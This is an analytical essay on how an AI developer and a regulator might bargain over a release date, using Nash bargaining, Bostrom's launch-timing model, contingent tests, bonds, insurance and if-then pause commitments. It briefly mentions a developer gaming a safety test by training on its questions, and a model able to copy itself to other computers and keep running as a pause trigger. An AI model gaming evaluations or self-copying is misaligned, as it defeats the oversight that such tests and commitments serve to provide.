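If r = 0.1, s = 0.5, B = 1 and L = 10, safety work removes about 39% of the remaining risk each year, halving it roughly every 17 months. The developer's preferred release date is 0.36 years away, a little over four months, and the regulator's is 4.97 years away. Each would release when its own risk estimate falls to about 1.7%. The dates differ because the developer's estimate is already close to that level, while the regulator's is far above it.

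The distance between the two dates has a simple form when the stakes are equal:

gap = ln(regulator's estimate ÷ developer's estimate) / s

In this example, the regulator's preferred release date is 4.6 years later than the developer's. This gap is the time that safety work needs to bring the regulator's risk estimate down from 20% to the developer's 2%. It doesn't depend on the benefit, the loss or the discount rate, and estimates of 40% and 4% would produce the same gap. The formula fails once the more optimistic party wants to release today, because a release date can't be in the past. For a developer with an estimate of 0.2%, the formula gives 9.2 years, but the true gap is only the 5.0 years that the regulator wants to wait.

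The formula can't separate probability from stakes either, since it contains only their product. A regulator who accepts the developer's 2% estimate but counts the loss as 100 would also ask for five years, and more evidence about probability would not resolve their disagreement about the size of the loss.

Slower safety work can make the developer want to release sooner and the regulator want to wait longer. If s, the speed of safety work, is 0.25 instead of 0.5, waiting benefits the developer too little and it wants to release today, while the regulator wants to wait 7.8 years. If s is 1, the developer wants to wait 0.8 years and the regulator 3.1 years. Slower progress than expected in safety research therefore widens this dispute even if neither party changes its estimate of today's risk.

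### The date they settle on without money

The date that the Nash solution picks depends on the default outcome.

Suppose first that the developer is free to release immediately. Immediate release is worth 0.8 to the developer and −1 to the regulator. A short delay would benefit the developer by at most 0.0035, and a delay of more than about nine months would leave it worse off than releasing today. The zone of agreement is therefore those nine months, and the Nash date is 0.48 years, just under six months. This is about six weeks later than the developer would have chosen alone, even though the regulator expects a disaster on balance.

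Even those six weeks depend on a threat the developer might not carry out. If talks fail, the developer's best move is to wait the four months it prefers and then release. If both sides know this and treat that date as the default, the developer has nothing to gain from any other date, so the agreed date is the developer's preferred date.

Now suppose the regulator can block release permanently, an outcome worth zero to both parties. The developer prefers release at any date to a permanent block. The regulator prefers release only after about 17 months, when its risk estimate has fallen to 10% and the expected loss no longer exceeds the benefit. The Nash date is 4.0 years, much closer to the regulator's preferred date than to the developer's, because the Nash product depends on proportional changes in each party's gain. Soon after 17 months, the regulator's gain is tiny, so another month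 of delay increases it by a large proportion, while reducing the developer's gain by less than 1%.

Changing the default moves the agreed date by three and a half years, even though the parties' risk estimates stay the same. The table shows the same calculation for other estimates, with dates in years from today. The last two columns cover the case where side payments are allowed. The payment is the amount the regulator gives the developer when the default is immediate release.

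| Developer's estimate | Regulator's estimate | Preferred dates | Agreed date if the developer may release | Agreed date if the regulator may block | Agreed date with side payments | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0.4 and 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.81 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.4 and 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.31 |
| 2% | 40% | 0.4 and 6.4 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 1.81 |
| 1% | 20% | 0 and 5.0 | 0 (no deal) | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
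| 5% | 20% | 2.2 and 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.68 |

When the developer may release and there are no payments, raising the regulator's risk estimate from 10% to 40% moves the agreed date by less than a day. The regulator wants more delay in every case but has nothing to offer in exchange. Raising the developer's estimate from 2% to 5% adds more than two years, and lowering it from 2% to 1% leaves no deal. When the regulator may block, its own estimate moves the date by years, while the developer's moves it by weeks or a few months.

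A regulator without a veto would therefore do better to try to persuade the developer of the risk than to document its own alarm. Persuasion may be difficult, though, since the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project changed their views very little.

Bargaining power also affects the agreed date, within a range set by the default. A party may have more power because it is more patient or has less to fear from a long negotiation, and theorists represent this by giving its gain a larger weight in the Nash product. Shifting all the weight from the developer to the regulator moves the date only from four months to nine if the default lets the developer release, but from 17 months to five years if it lets the regulator block.

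### What side payments change

Suppose the parties can also transfer money, and that a unit of money is worth as much to one as to the other. They can then choose the date that creates the largest total value and use the payment to divide it. The total for a given date is

total value = e^(−rt) × [2B − (sum of the two estimates) × L × e^(−st)]

This is twice the value that a single person would see if their estimate were 11%, the average of the two. The agreed date is therefore the one that person would prefer, 3.8 years. It's the same under either default, because the default doesn't affect which date creates the most value. Since the estimates affect the date only through their average, a one-percentage-point change in either party's estimate has the same effect.

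If the losses differ, the average weights each estimate by its holder's loss. The estimate of a regulator who would lose 30 gets three times the weight of the estimate of a developer who would lose 10, so the weighted estimate is 15.5%. The larger total loss also pushes the date back, to about 5.8 years.

The payment does depend on the default. The Nash solution for two parties who can pay each other gives them equal gains. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009), which applies the solution to a market for recommendations, traces the 50–50 split to its symmetry axiom, the requirement that a rule treat interchangeable parties alike. If the developer may release at once, the calculation runs as follows:

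- At 3.8 years, release is worth 0.66 to the developer and 0.48 to the regulator, 1.14 in total.
- The default is worth 0.8 and −1, or −0.2 in total, so the deal creates 1.34, and each party's half is 0.67.
- Before any payment the developer has lost 0.14 by waiting. The regulator must make up that loss and add the 0.67, which comes to 0.81.

Bargaining power now affects only the payment, which ranges from 0.14 if the regulator holds all the power to 1.48 if the developer does. If the default is the developer's preferred date rather than release today, the payment falls to 0.63, so the threat of releasing today is worth about 0.18 to the developer.

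If the regulator may block, the developer pays the regulator instead. The payment is about 0.09, and it brings the date forward by less than three months, from 4.0 years to 3.8. Allowing payments adds less than 0.002 to the total value, which hardly justifies arranging them. Payments matter most when the worried party has no veto. When the developer may release, they raise the total value from 0.26 to 1.14.

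Neither party believes the 11% estimate, and the deal is good only when each party judges it by its own estimate. If the developer's 2% is right, waiting 3.8 years leaves each party with 0.66 before payments, compared with a possible 0.80. If the regulator's 20% is right, each has 0.48, compared with a possible 0.51. The six-month date that the parties reach without money is nearly ideal if the developer is right, but leaves each party with −0.54 if the regulator is right. With these stakes, using money to split the difference protects against a large loss in exchange for a much smaller one, although a developer certain of its 2% has no reason to see it that way.

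### Where the assumptions strain

A payment of 0.81 is four fifths of the benefit that release brings to one party. At an estimate of 40%, the regulator would pay 1.81, which is more than the whole benefit. Few regulators have a budget for buying delay, and voters may object to paying a company to keep a dangerous product off the market. But even if the regulator can spend at most 0.1, the Nash date is about a year and a half, three times as long as with no payment. The regulator could also offer something other than cash, such as access to public computing facilities, provided the developer values it about as much as the regulator does.

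A harder problem is that money may not measure the loss. In the model, ten units of revenue can offset ten units of harm. That is plausible for a wave of fraud, but a regulator might refuse to accept mass deaths at any price, and the parties would again be bargaining over the date alone.

The calculations also assume that each party knows the other's estimate. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020), a study of rules for allocating items, proves that the Nash solution isn't "strategyproof", meaning that a party can sometimes gain by lying. In its example, an agent raises its utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by misreporting. In the date model, a regulator with a veto gains by exaggerating the risk, since a claim of 40% moves the date from 4.0 years to 5.3, which it prefers. But a regulator that must pay for delay gains by understating the risk. If it claims 10%, its payment falls from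 0.81 to 0.31, a saving much larger than its loss from the earlier date of 2.6 years.

*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) changes Nash's problem only by assuming that each party alone knows what failure would be worth to it. In the date model, a party's risk estimate affects both the value of failure and the value of every possible date, so hiding the estimate hides both. Designing a way for a regulator to get a developer to reveal its estimate is a separate problem.

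The preferred dates also depend on the rate s, but nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* stresses. In that paper's scenario, which relies on judgements from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a laboratory that gave all its computing power to safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. This makes s about 2.9 per year, nearly six times the illustrative rate. The preferred dates would then be 0.6 and 1.4 years away, and the gap between them would shrink from years to about ten months. Two parties who agree on today's risk could reach opposite conclusions about a delay because one expects an s of 2.9 and the other 0.25.

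The same paper separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of running existing models. A pause prevents only the first. The date formula includes only the harm that release might cause, so it omits the harm existing models could do during the wait, which could be large if they are already dangerous.

Other models also let safety improve with time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies two states racing to deploy human-level AI, where the chance that a system is safe rises at a fixed learning rate. Both states share an initial risk estimate close to 100%, because deployment without any safety work is almost certain to fail. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a threshold of safe capability rises at a constant rate that the competing firms can't influence, and danger arises when they exceed it. Faster safety progress and a lower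 discount rate both make it easier for the firms to slow down together. In the date model, a lower discount rate also favors delay. Lowering it from 10% to 5% lengthens the regulator's preferred wait from 5.0 years to 6.2. But faster safety progress shortens that wait, because the regulator gets the safety improvements it was waiting for sooner.

Parties who can't agree on the rate might choose a rule that doesn't need one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) lists thirteen possible states of the technology, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and several other features. The regulator in the paper assigns no probabilities to these states. It measures a rule's shortfall in each state as the extra chance of catastrophe compared with what a regulator who knew the state could have achieved, and looks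 for the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest. This avoids an argument over probabilities, but the parties would still have to agree on the list, and one extreme state can decide the result.

Finally, both parties have to keep to the agreed date. If the regulator pays its 0.81 on signing, the developer can keep the money, release after four months and end up 0.14 better off than if it had waited. Payment on the release date would remove that temptation, but discounting raises the sum to about 1.18. The regulator would want to extend the date by 14 months, because after 3.8 years its own risk estimate is still 3%. A developer that expects an extension will ask for more money at the start or refuse to sign.

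Even if both parties keep to the agreed date, a third may not slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a leading developer that pauses for a year to work on safety while a rival keeps racing. The pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the danger ends once the leader has safely finished, but only from 99% to 94% if the danger lasts until the rival has finished too. In the date model, the rival reduces how much risk waiting removes, so both the developer and the regulator should want a shorter delay than the formula gives.

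### Bostrom's optimal launch date

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), uses a model with the same mathematical form. Bostrom asks when humanity should launch AI far more capable than people if all that matters is the life expectancy of people alive today. The model has one decision-maker and no bargaining, so it gives a preferred date rather than an agreed one.

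Bostrom assumes that an average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching today gives a longer expected lifespan than never launching as long as the chance of failure is below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

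Allowing a delay turns this into a question of timing. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the chance of failure, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's optimal delay is

delay = ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r

where p is the initial risk, m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r now stands for the speed of safety progress, which the earlier formulas called s. A negative result again means launching at once. The formula gives these delays in years:

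| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

A higher initial risk never shortens the delay. The longest delays come when safety progress is moderate or slow. Delays are shorter when progress is very fast because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow because the risk falls too little to justify the deaths that would occur during the wait. The risks accepted at launch are high. A world whose risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year would wait 8.8 years and then launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

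Rewriting Bostrom's formula in the terms of the date model shows the reason for that tolerance. The discount rate is today's death rate, 2.5% a year. A successful launch adds 1,360 years to the 40 a person already has, so B is 1,360. A failed launch loses both those years and the 40, so L is 1,400. L is therefore about 1.03 times B, compared with ten times in the illustration. With Bostrom's weights and an s of 0.5, the 2% developer would launch today and the 20% regulator would wait 2.9 years instead of 5.0.

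Discounting works differently in the two models for the same reason. In the illustration, a higher discount rate brings the date forward. In Bostrom's basic model, a 3% discount rate delays it from 9.4 years to 11.3 when the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Most of the benefit in his model lies centuries ahead, so discounting removes nearly all of it, while the ordinary lifespan at risk is much nearer. The loss therefore rises to about 2.3 times the benefit. If life after launch is also much better than life today, the effect can reverse, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

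In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the speed of safety progress changes over time. He expects unusually fast progress just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also considers running tests during the pause and using the results to decide when to deploy, instead of fixing a date in advance.

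Bargaining could be much easier if most progress comes early. If s is 2 during the first year after the system is built and 0.1 from then on, the illustrative developer's preferred date is 0.7 years and the regulator's is exactly one year, because neither sees much point in waiting once the fast progress has ended. Their dates are less than four months apart, even though their risk estimates differ tenfold. Whether progress follows this pattern is an empirical question that may deserve more of the negotiators' time than the initial estimates do.

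People who agree about the risk may still want different dates. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have less time to wait, and people with hard lives have less to lose, so both groups should prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable do. He adds that a person's stated preference may instead reflect a different belief about the danger, love for a grandchild, or a wish for profit or glory. These other possible explanations make it even harder to infer people's risk estimates from the dates they prefer.

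The main objection is that the model counts only people who already exist. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially jarring coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves the interests of future generations to other work, and that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Häggström replies that an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, and fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally.

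Bostrom's formula omits the value of future generations, which a failed launch would destroy and waiting would leave intact. Including it makes the optimal delay much longer. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay is 9.4 years without this value. The delay grows to about 17 years if the value equals one extra 1,400-year life for each person now alive, and to about 39 years if it equals ten such lives. The calculation is only a sketch, and it ignores other dangers that might end civilisation during the wait. But Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" similarly concluded that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction.

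Not everyone accepts that future people should have so much weight. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes the view that the possibility of extinction puts AI beyond the standard tools for judging policy. On this view, Bostrom's focus on living people is closer to how governments usually decide. Häggström doubts that this focus reflects what living people want. He thinks most of them care about more than their own well-being, and that an average person offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse would find the offer absurd.

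Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches. In a negotiation, that demand would change the default to no launch unless a majority approves. In the illustration without payments, the same change of default moved the date from six months to four years. The dispute over future generations is about the size of the loss, and no evidence about AI systems would settle it. Two negotiators who agreed on the 50% and on the speed of safety research could still want dates nearly thirty years apart.

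## Agreements that let later evidence set the date

A developer and a regulator who disagree about the risk can sign an agreement without setting a release date if they include a *contingent term*, a clause whose effect depends on an event or test result that nobody knows yet. Such terms are common in business. The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen* describes a builder who insists that he can finish a room in two months and a customer who doubts it. If the price depends on when he finishes, they don't have to agree on how long the work will take.

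Lax and Sebenius, two writers on deal-making, argue that parties can profit from differences in their forecasts. In their example, the owner of an electronics company expects it to grow quickly, a would-be buyer is sceptical, and no price suits both. The buyer could pay part of the price now and the rest only if the company does well. The owner expects to get the second payment, while the buyer expects it to cost little. The owner's willingness to accept those terms may also reassure the buyer about the company.

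### A date tied to a test

Suppose the developer's system is either dangerous, with a 40% chance of causing the harm if released today, or benign, with no chance of causing it. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous, and the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance, so their overall risk estimates are 2% and 20%, as before. The benefit of 1, the loss of 10 and the yearly rates are the same as in the date model. The calculations are again an original illustration.

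A perfect test will be ready in one year. If it shows that the system is benign, both parties want to release at once, which is worth 0.905 in today's terms. If it shows that the system is dangerous, both put the risk at 40%, and the date formula gives both the same preferred date, about 6.4 years from now, which is worth 0.441. A rule that follows the test is therefore worth:

- 0.95 × 0.905 + 0.05 × 0.441 = 0.88 to the developer
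- 0.50 × 0.905 + 0.50 × 0.441 = 0.67 to the regulator

The developer's best fixed date was worth 0.80 to the developer, and the regulator's was worth 0.51 to the regulator. Each therefore prefers the rule to choosing the fixed date itself. The rule's total value of 1.55 is also well above 1.14, the most they could reach with a fixed date and side payments.

The developer gains from waiting a year for the test, even though it is 95% sure that the test will find nothing. By its own estimate, it loses about 0.09 from the delay compared with releasing today. But releasing a dangerous system today would be worth −3, and the test would raise that to 0.44, an improvement worth 0.17 even at a probability of 5%. A regulator with no veto and no money could therefore get the developer to wait a year for a test, although it could get only about six weeks of extra delay by arguing over a fixed date. This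 depends on the developer bearing the loss. If the developer would lose only 1 from the harm instead of 10, it would rather release today.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test fails 90% of dangerous systems and passes 90% of benign ones, a pass divides each party's odds of danger by nine, and a failure multiplies them by nine. The regulator's odds start at 19 times the developer's and stay at 19 times after either result.

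| | Chance the system is dangerous (developer, regulator) | Risk estimate for release today (developer, regulator) | Preferred date in years from today (developer, regulator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5%, 50% | 2%, 20% | 0.4, 5.0 |
| After a pass | 0.6%, 10% | 0.2%, 4% | 1.0, 1.8 |
| After a failure | 32%, 90% | 13%, 36% | 4.1, 6.1 |

The gap between the parties' preferred release dates shrinks from 4.6 years to nine months if the system passes and to about two years if it fails. Suppose the parties agree to release at one year if the system passes and at 5.8 years if it fails. That rule is worth 0.84 to the developer and 0.57 to the regulator, so both still prefer it to their own best fixed dates.

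The parties would hardly need a contract if the test were perfect, because they would want the same thing once they saw the result. When the test is imperfect, one party will want to change the agreed date whatever the result. After a pass, the regulator would like to delay release by another nine months, though it estimates that the extra delay is worth less than 0.02. After a failure, the developer would like to release almost two years before the agreed date.

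### What makes a test usable

With the perfect test, the developer prefers the rule to its own best fixed date only if the result arrives within about two years, while the regulator would wait about five and a half. A test that takes three years to build is therefore no use in this negotiation unless the regulator can block release in the meantime.

A developer can also make a test unreliable, deliberately or by accident, for example by training the system on the test questions. Suppose the test passes every benign system but misses some dangerous ones. The regulator still prefers the original rule to its best fixed date as long as the test misses no more than about 19% of dangerous systems. Such mistakes matter much less to the developer because it thinks the system is very unlikely to be dangerous. Even if the test missed every dangerous system, the developer would still value the rule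 at about 0.80. It therefore has little reason to pay for a more accurate test, while the regulator has good reason to want someone independent to design and run the test.

Both parties also have to think the test is informative. If the regulator thinks even a dangerous system would always pass, it will see the rule as release after one year, which it values at −0.19. It will then refuse, even if the developer finds the test informative. Shared tests may be hard to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the sceptical and concerned participants mostly named different questions that would change their minds.

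Finally, before they see any results, the parties need to agree on details such as the exact version of the system to be tested, the pass mark, who runs the test, and what happens if the result is unclear or late. Once the result is known, each party can tell which reading of the rules will favour it. The parties could gather the evidence in a regulatory sandbox, where a company operates a product under supervision and temporary rules, but they would still have to decide beforehand what the evidence would mean.

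### Money tied to the harm

The parties can also bet on the harm itself. A developer that promises to pay the regulator a sum S if harm occurs expects to pay less than the regulator expects to receive. If their risk estimates are p_D and p_R, the difference is their joint *speculative gain*:

joint speculative gain = (p_R − p_D) × S

With estimates of 2% and 20% and a stake of 1, the two parties together expect to gain 0.18. The regulator can pay for the promise in advance, and the price determines how they split the gain. At a price of 0.11, each expects to come out 0.09 ahead. The gain exists only because their estimates differ, so it is debatable whether the deal makes anyone better off.

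Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the same calculation to a bonus. Jessie is negotiating a contract with a team called the Sharks and thinks they have a 60% chance of winning the title, while the Sharks think they have a 10% chance. Each dollar of bonus for winning has an expected value of 60 cents to Jessie and an expected cost of 10 cents to the Sharks, for a joint gain of 50 cents. The Sharks will pay a bonus of at most $10 million, so the joint gain is at most $5 million.

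A promise to pay for harm can shorten the wait before release. When the regulator could block release and no money changed hands, the parties agreed to wait 4.0 years, which was worth 0.65 to the developer and 0.49 to the regulator. Suppose the developer instead offers to pay 10 if harm occurs, which would cover the regulator's whole loss, and asks to release after one year. This offer is worth 0.69 to the developer and 0.90 to the regulator, so both prefer it to waiting three more years, even though neither has changed its mind about the risk.

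That is good for the regulator only if the developer can pay. If the developer has only 1 unit to lose, release after one year is worth −0.08 to the regulator, which would prefer no release at all. For the regulator to do as well as it did with the four-year date, the developer must be able to pay at least 6.2, more than six times what it gains from release. Promising a larger payment doesn't help, because the speculative gain depends on what the developer can pay. A disaster serious enough to trigger the payment might also destroy much of the developer's value.

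Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to cover the damages a court could award. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that such a firm has less reason to be careful, because its losses are capped. The developer could instead post a *bond*, money that it deposits in advance and forfeits if harm occurs. An independent party would hold the deposit in *escrow*, releasing it only under the agreed conditions. But few companies can lock up several times the value of a product. The deposit would also have to earn interest, because at a 10% discount rate, five years without interest would cost the developer 39% of the deposit, far more than the 2% it expects to forfeit.

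Insurance would spread the cost. The developer would pay a premium that the insurer sets from its own estimate of the risk. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised mutual insurer. He accepts that insurance can make firms careless, and that the benefit therefore depends on how well the insurer monitors them. Disagreement about the risk is another reason to make insurance compulsory. If the insurer puts the risk at 10%, a developer that puts it at 2% will think the premium is about five times too high and won't buy the cover voluntarily.

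The same optimism weakens liability law. If a developer puts the risk at 2% and a regulator puts it at 20%, a court would have to charge the developer ten times the harm to make it as cautious as the regulator.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* defends liability as a deterrent, even though a catastrophe could leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. It argues that a developer can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so the fear of paying for a survivable disaster should discourage it from risking an unsurvivable one. In the paper's two-player race, liability stops reckless deployment only when it reaches twice the loss that the catastrophe causes each player. That seems far more than any company could pay, and the argument also fails for a developer that thinks the survivable disasters are under control.

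The parties could solve the collection problem by reversing the order of payment. The developer would pay the regulator 1 today, and the regulator would pay back a larger sum later if no harm had occurred. If we ignore interest, the developer would accept any repayment above 1/0.98, or about 1.02, and the regulator would offer up to 1/0.80, or 1.25. This deal works even if nobody can collect after a disaster. But it only gives the regulator extra money to spend beforehand, not protection from the disaster.

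### The seabed-mining talks

Diplomats have negotiated contingent financial terms for an industry that didn't yet exist. At the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea (1973–1982), governments argued over what companies should pay to mine metals from the deep ocean floor outside national waters. Many developing countries expected the mines to be very profitable and wanted a large share for the new international authority. Mining companies and their governments warned that heavy charges would leave no profits to share.

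The 1982 convention let each company choose between two ways to pay. It could pay a charge on the value of the metals, set at 5% for the first ten years of production and 12% afterwards, or a lower charge plus a share of its net proceeds that rose with the mine's profitability. In the early period, the authority would take 35% of the proceeds that represented a return on investment below 10%, and 50% of those above a 20% return. The top rate would later rise to 70%. A government that expected huge profits and a company that expected thin ones could accept these terms without agreeing on a forecast, because the government could look forward to the high rates and the company could expect to pay mostly the low ones.

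*Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) analyses these negotiations and the US decision to reject their results. Sebenius's earlier article, *The computer as mediator*, examines how analytic models are used in complex policy negotiations, including these. If the parties see a model as independent and credible, they can use it to learn about the problem, find possible trades, and leave an entrenched position without seeming to give in to an opponent. He warns that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values or ideologies clash. A model of AI risk that all the parties trust might have the same uses and limit.

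No commercial mine operated under the 1982 rates. A 1994 agreement replaced them with general principles, which are summarised in the International Seabed Authority's workshop report *DSM* (2017). For example, payments should be fair and within the range of those for mining on land. Even that comparison is hard to apply. Royalties on land are typically between 4% and 6%, but governments apply them to gross sales, net sales, the value at the mine head or average metal prices, sometimes after deducting transport and insurance (International Seabed Authority, 2022). Two parties who agree on 5% may therefore expect quite different payments.

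Later economic models of seabed mining still disagree about how quickly production would grow, what refining would cost and whether to count the manganese. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) explains these disagreements and concludes that the unknowns affect the result far more than the exact royalty rate does. The authority's council was still discussing payments, incentives and profit sharing in March 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 11 March 2026* (2026). The sliding scale helped diplomats finish a text in 1982, but the text didn't satisfy the United States, and nobody knows whether the scale would have lasted once some mines turned out to be rich.

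### Influence tied to predictions

A developer and a regulator usually have more decisions to make together after a release. If they set up a board, or even an AI system, to make those decisions, they need to decide how much weight it should give to each side. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that if the parties have different priors, these weights should change as evidence comes in.

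A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. John Harsanyi's standard result is that when the parties share a prior, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell use an example to show that this can fail when the parties have different priors. Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. A robot will divide the cake, and each of them gets 20 units of utility from half of it, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed pair of weights can give both of them that much.

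The general rule is that the policy judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and changes the weights according to how well each party predicted what the decision-maker has observed:

new weight is proportional to old weight × probability that the party gave to the observation

Suppose a board starts by giving the developer and the regulator equal weights of 0.5, and then sees a result to which the developer had given a probability of 0.9 and the regulator 0.3. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives new weights of 0.75 for the developer and 0.25 for the regulator. After a second result with the same probabilities, the weights become 0.90 and 0.10. The calculation is the same as Bayes' rule for someone who begins with even odds on which party is right.

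The 5.8-year date in the imperfect-test example comes from this rule. The developer gave a failure a probability of only 14%, and the regulator gave it 50%, so a failure raises the regulator's weight from 0.50 to 0.78. The best date with those weights is 5.8 years, while a board that kept the weights equal would choose 5.4 years. The extra five or six months arise because the developer thought a failure was less likely than the regulator did, and the developer accepts them at signing because it doesn't expect a failure.

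The rule gives more weight to the party that better predicts what the board will observe, even if that party is wrong about harm. The regulator in the earlier example suspected that the tests couldn't detect the fault, so it expected the system to pass whether or not it was dangerous. If the parties began with equal weights, five passes in a row would raise the regulator's weight slightly, to about 0.51, although the developer might regard those passes as a complete vindication.

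The loser will want to renegotiate. Once the robot sees a red cake, Bob gets nothing, and he would do better to demand half. Critch and Russell note that their approach helps only if the parties still uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. They leave for later work the case where the parties keep some control over the system, as a government and a company surely would. After only five results like the one above, the regulator's weight would be about 0.004. A public body can't easily give up nearly all its influence over a dangerous technology because it lost a series of bets, and voters may not think an earlier board had any right to agree to that.

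The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's priors and have finished learning from each other's opinions. It doesn't determine the starting weights, so the parties still have to bargain over them.

### Signing before the evidence arrives

The parties have to commit to all these terms while they are still uncertain, because nobody will bet on an outcome they already know is wrong. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar case for some deals about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It argues that some valuable deals will no longer be possible if people follow the usual advice to postpone such large commitments until they know more and have had time to reflect.

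In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage from AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. A guaranteed 100 units is then as good as the gamble, while an even split would give each country 5,000. A deal therefore leaves a surplus of 9,800 units beyond the 200 that the two countries together need to accept it. On average, new information can only reduce this surplus. If both come to believe that one side has a 90% chance of winning, it falls to 6,016, and at 99% it falls to 879.

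Forethought specifies that none of its deals depends on disagreement about the odds. Its two countries gain because they dislike risk, whereas the developer and regulator gain from a bet because they disagree about the odds. Different beliefs could prevent the resource-sharing deal. If each country thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand more than 6,300 of the 10,000 units.

Enforcement is difficult for both kinds of deal. Escrow works for wealth the parties already have, but it can't hold wealth that AI has yet to create, and courts often won't enforce a promise to hand over uncertain future income. Two great powers have no court above them, and the one that pulls ahead has a strong reason to break the agreement. Forethought suggests they could make shorter agreements and renegotiate in stages, and cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30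 years. But the stronger side will get better terms at each renegotiation, so both may race to be stronger by the time the agreement expires.

The essay also warns that people may sign away too much before they understand what they are giving up. As one safeguard, it proposes capping how much anyone may stake, for example at 10% of their claim on future resources. A similar limit could help with the sore-loser problem. If a board's rules kept each party's weight above 0.2, say, both would give up some of the gain they expected from their predictions, but the loser would have more reason to stay.

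### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a precaution if an AI system reaches a specified level of danger. A developer might promise to stop training stronger models if one of its models can copy itself to other computers and keep running without help, and not to resume until the developer can show that it has adequate safeguards. AI companies have published such policies, and some supporters of a pause would prefer it to start when a condition like this is met rather than immediately.

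A conditional pause is appealing partly because the parties hold different beliefs. Suppose the developer would lose 0.5 if it paused, while the regulator would gain 0.5 from the pause if the model has the dangerous ability and nothing otherwise. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model will reach the trigger, and the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance. The developer would lose 0.5 for certain from an immediate pause, but its expected loss from a conditional one is 0.05, a tenth as much. The regulator values either pause at 0.3.

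A conditional pause also lets a developer continue everything it is already doing, and lets safety researchers keep studying more capable models until the trigger is reached. The condition matches a principle many people already accept, that nobody should build a very dangerous system. However, an immediate pause is easier to explain, leaves less room for gaming, and avoids the risk that a developer passes the dangerous point before a test detects it. Setting the trigger well below the dangerous level reduces that risk, but it also makes the developer more likely to have to stop, so the developer will want more in return for signing.

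The low expected loss that persuaded the developer to sign also creates a weakness, because the developer didn't expect to have to pause. If the model reaches the trigger, the developer's loss rises from an expected 0.05 to an actual 0.5, which gives it a strong reason to decide that the test was faulty or the ability is less dangerous than people thought. A bond that the developer forfeits if it doesn't pause would weaken that incentive. Unlike a payment for catastrophic harm, the bond would come due while there was still a company to pay it and a court to collect it.

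A trigger also sets only the start of the pause. To end it, the parties have to agree that the safeguards are adequate, which can bring back the original dispute. In the test example, both parties accepted that the system had failed, but the developer still wanted to release it two years before the regulator did. If the commitment doesn't include a test for resuming, they will have to negotiate the end date during the pause, when every month of argument costs the developer money.

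## Deals that each side accepts for contradictory reasons

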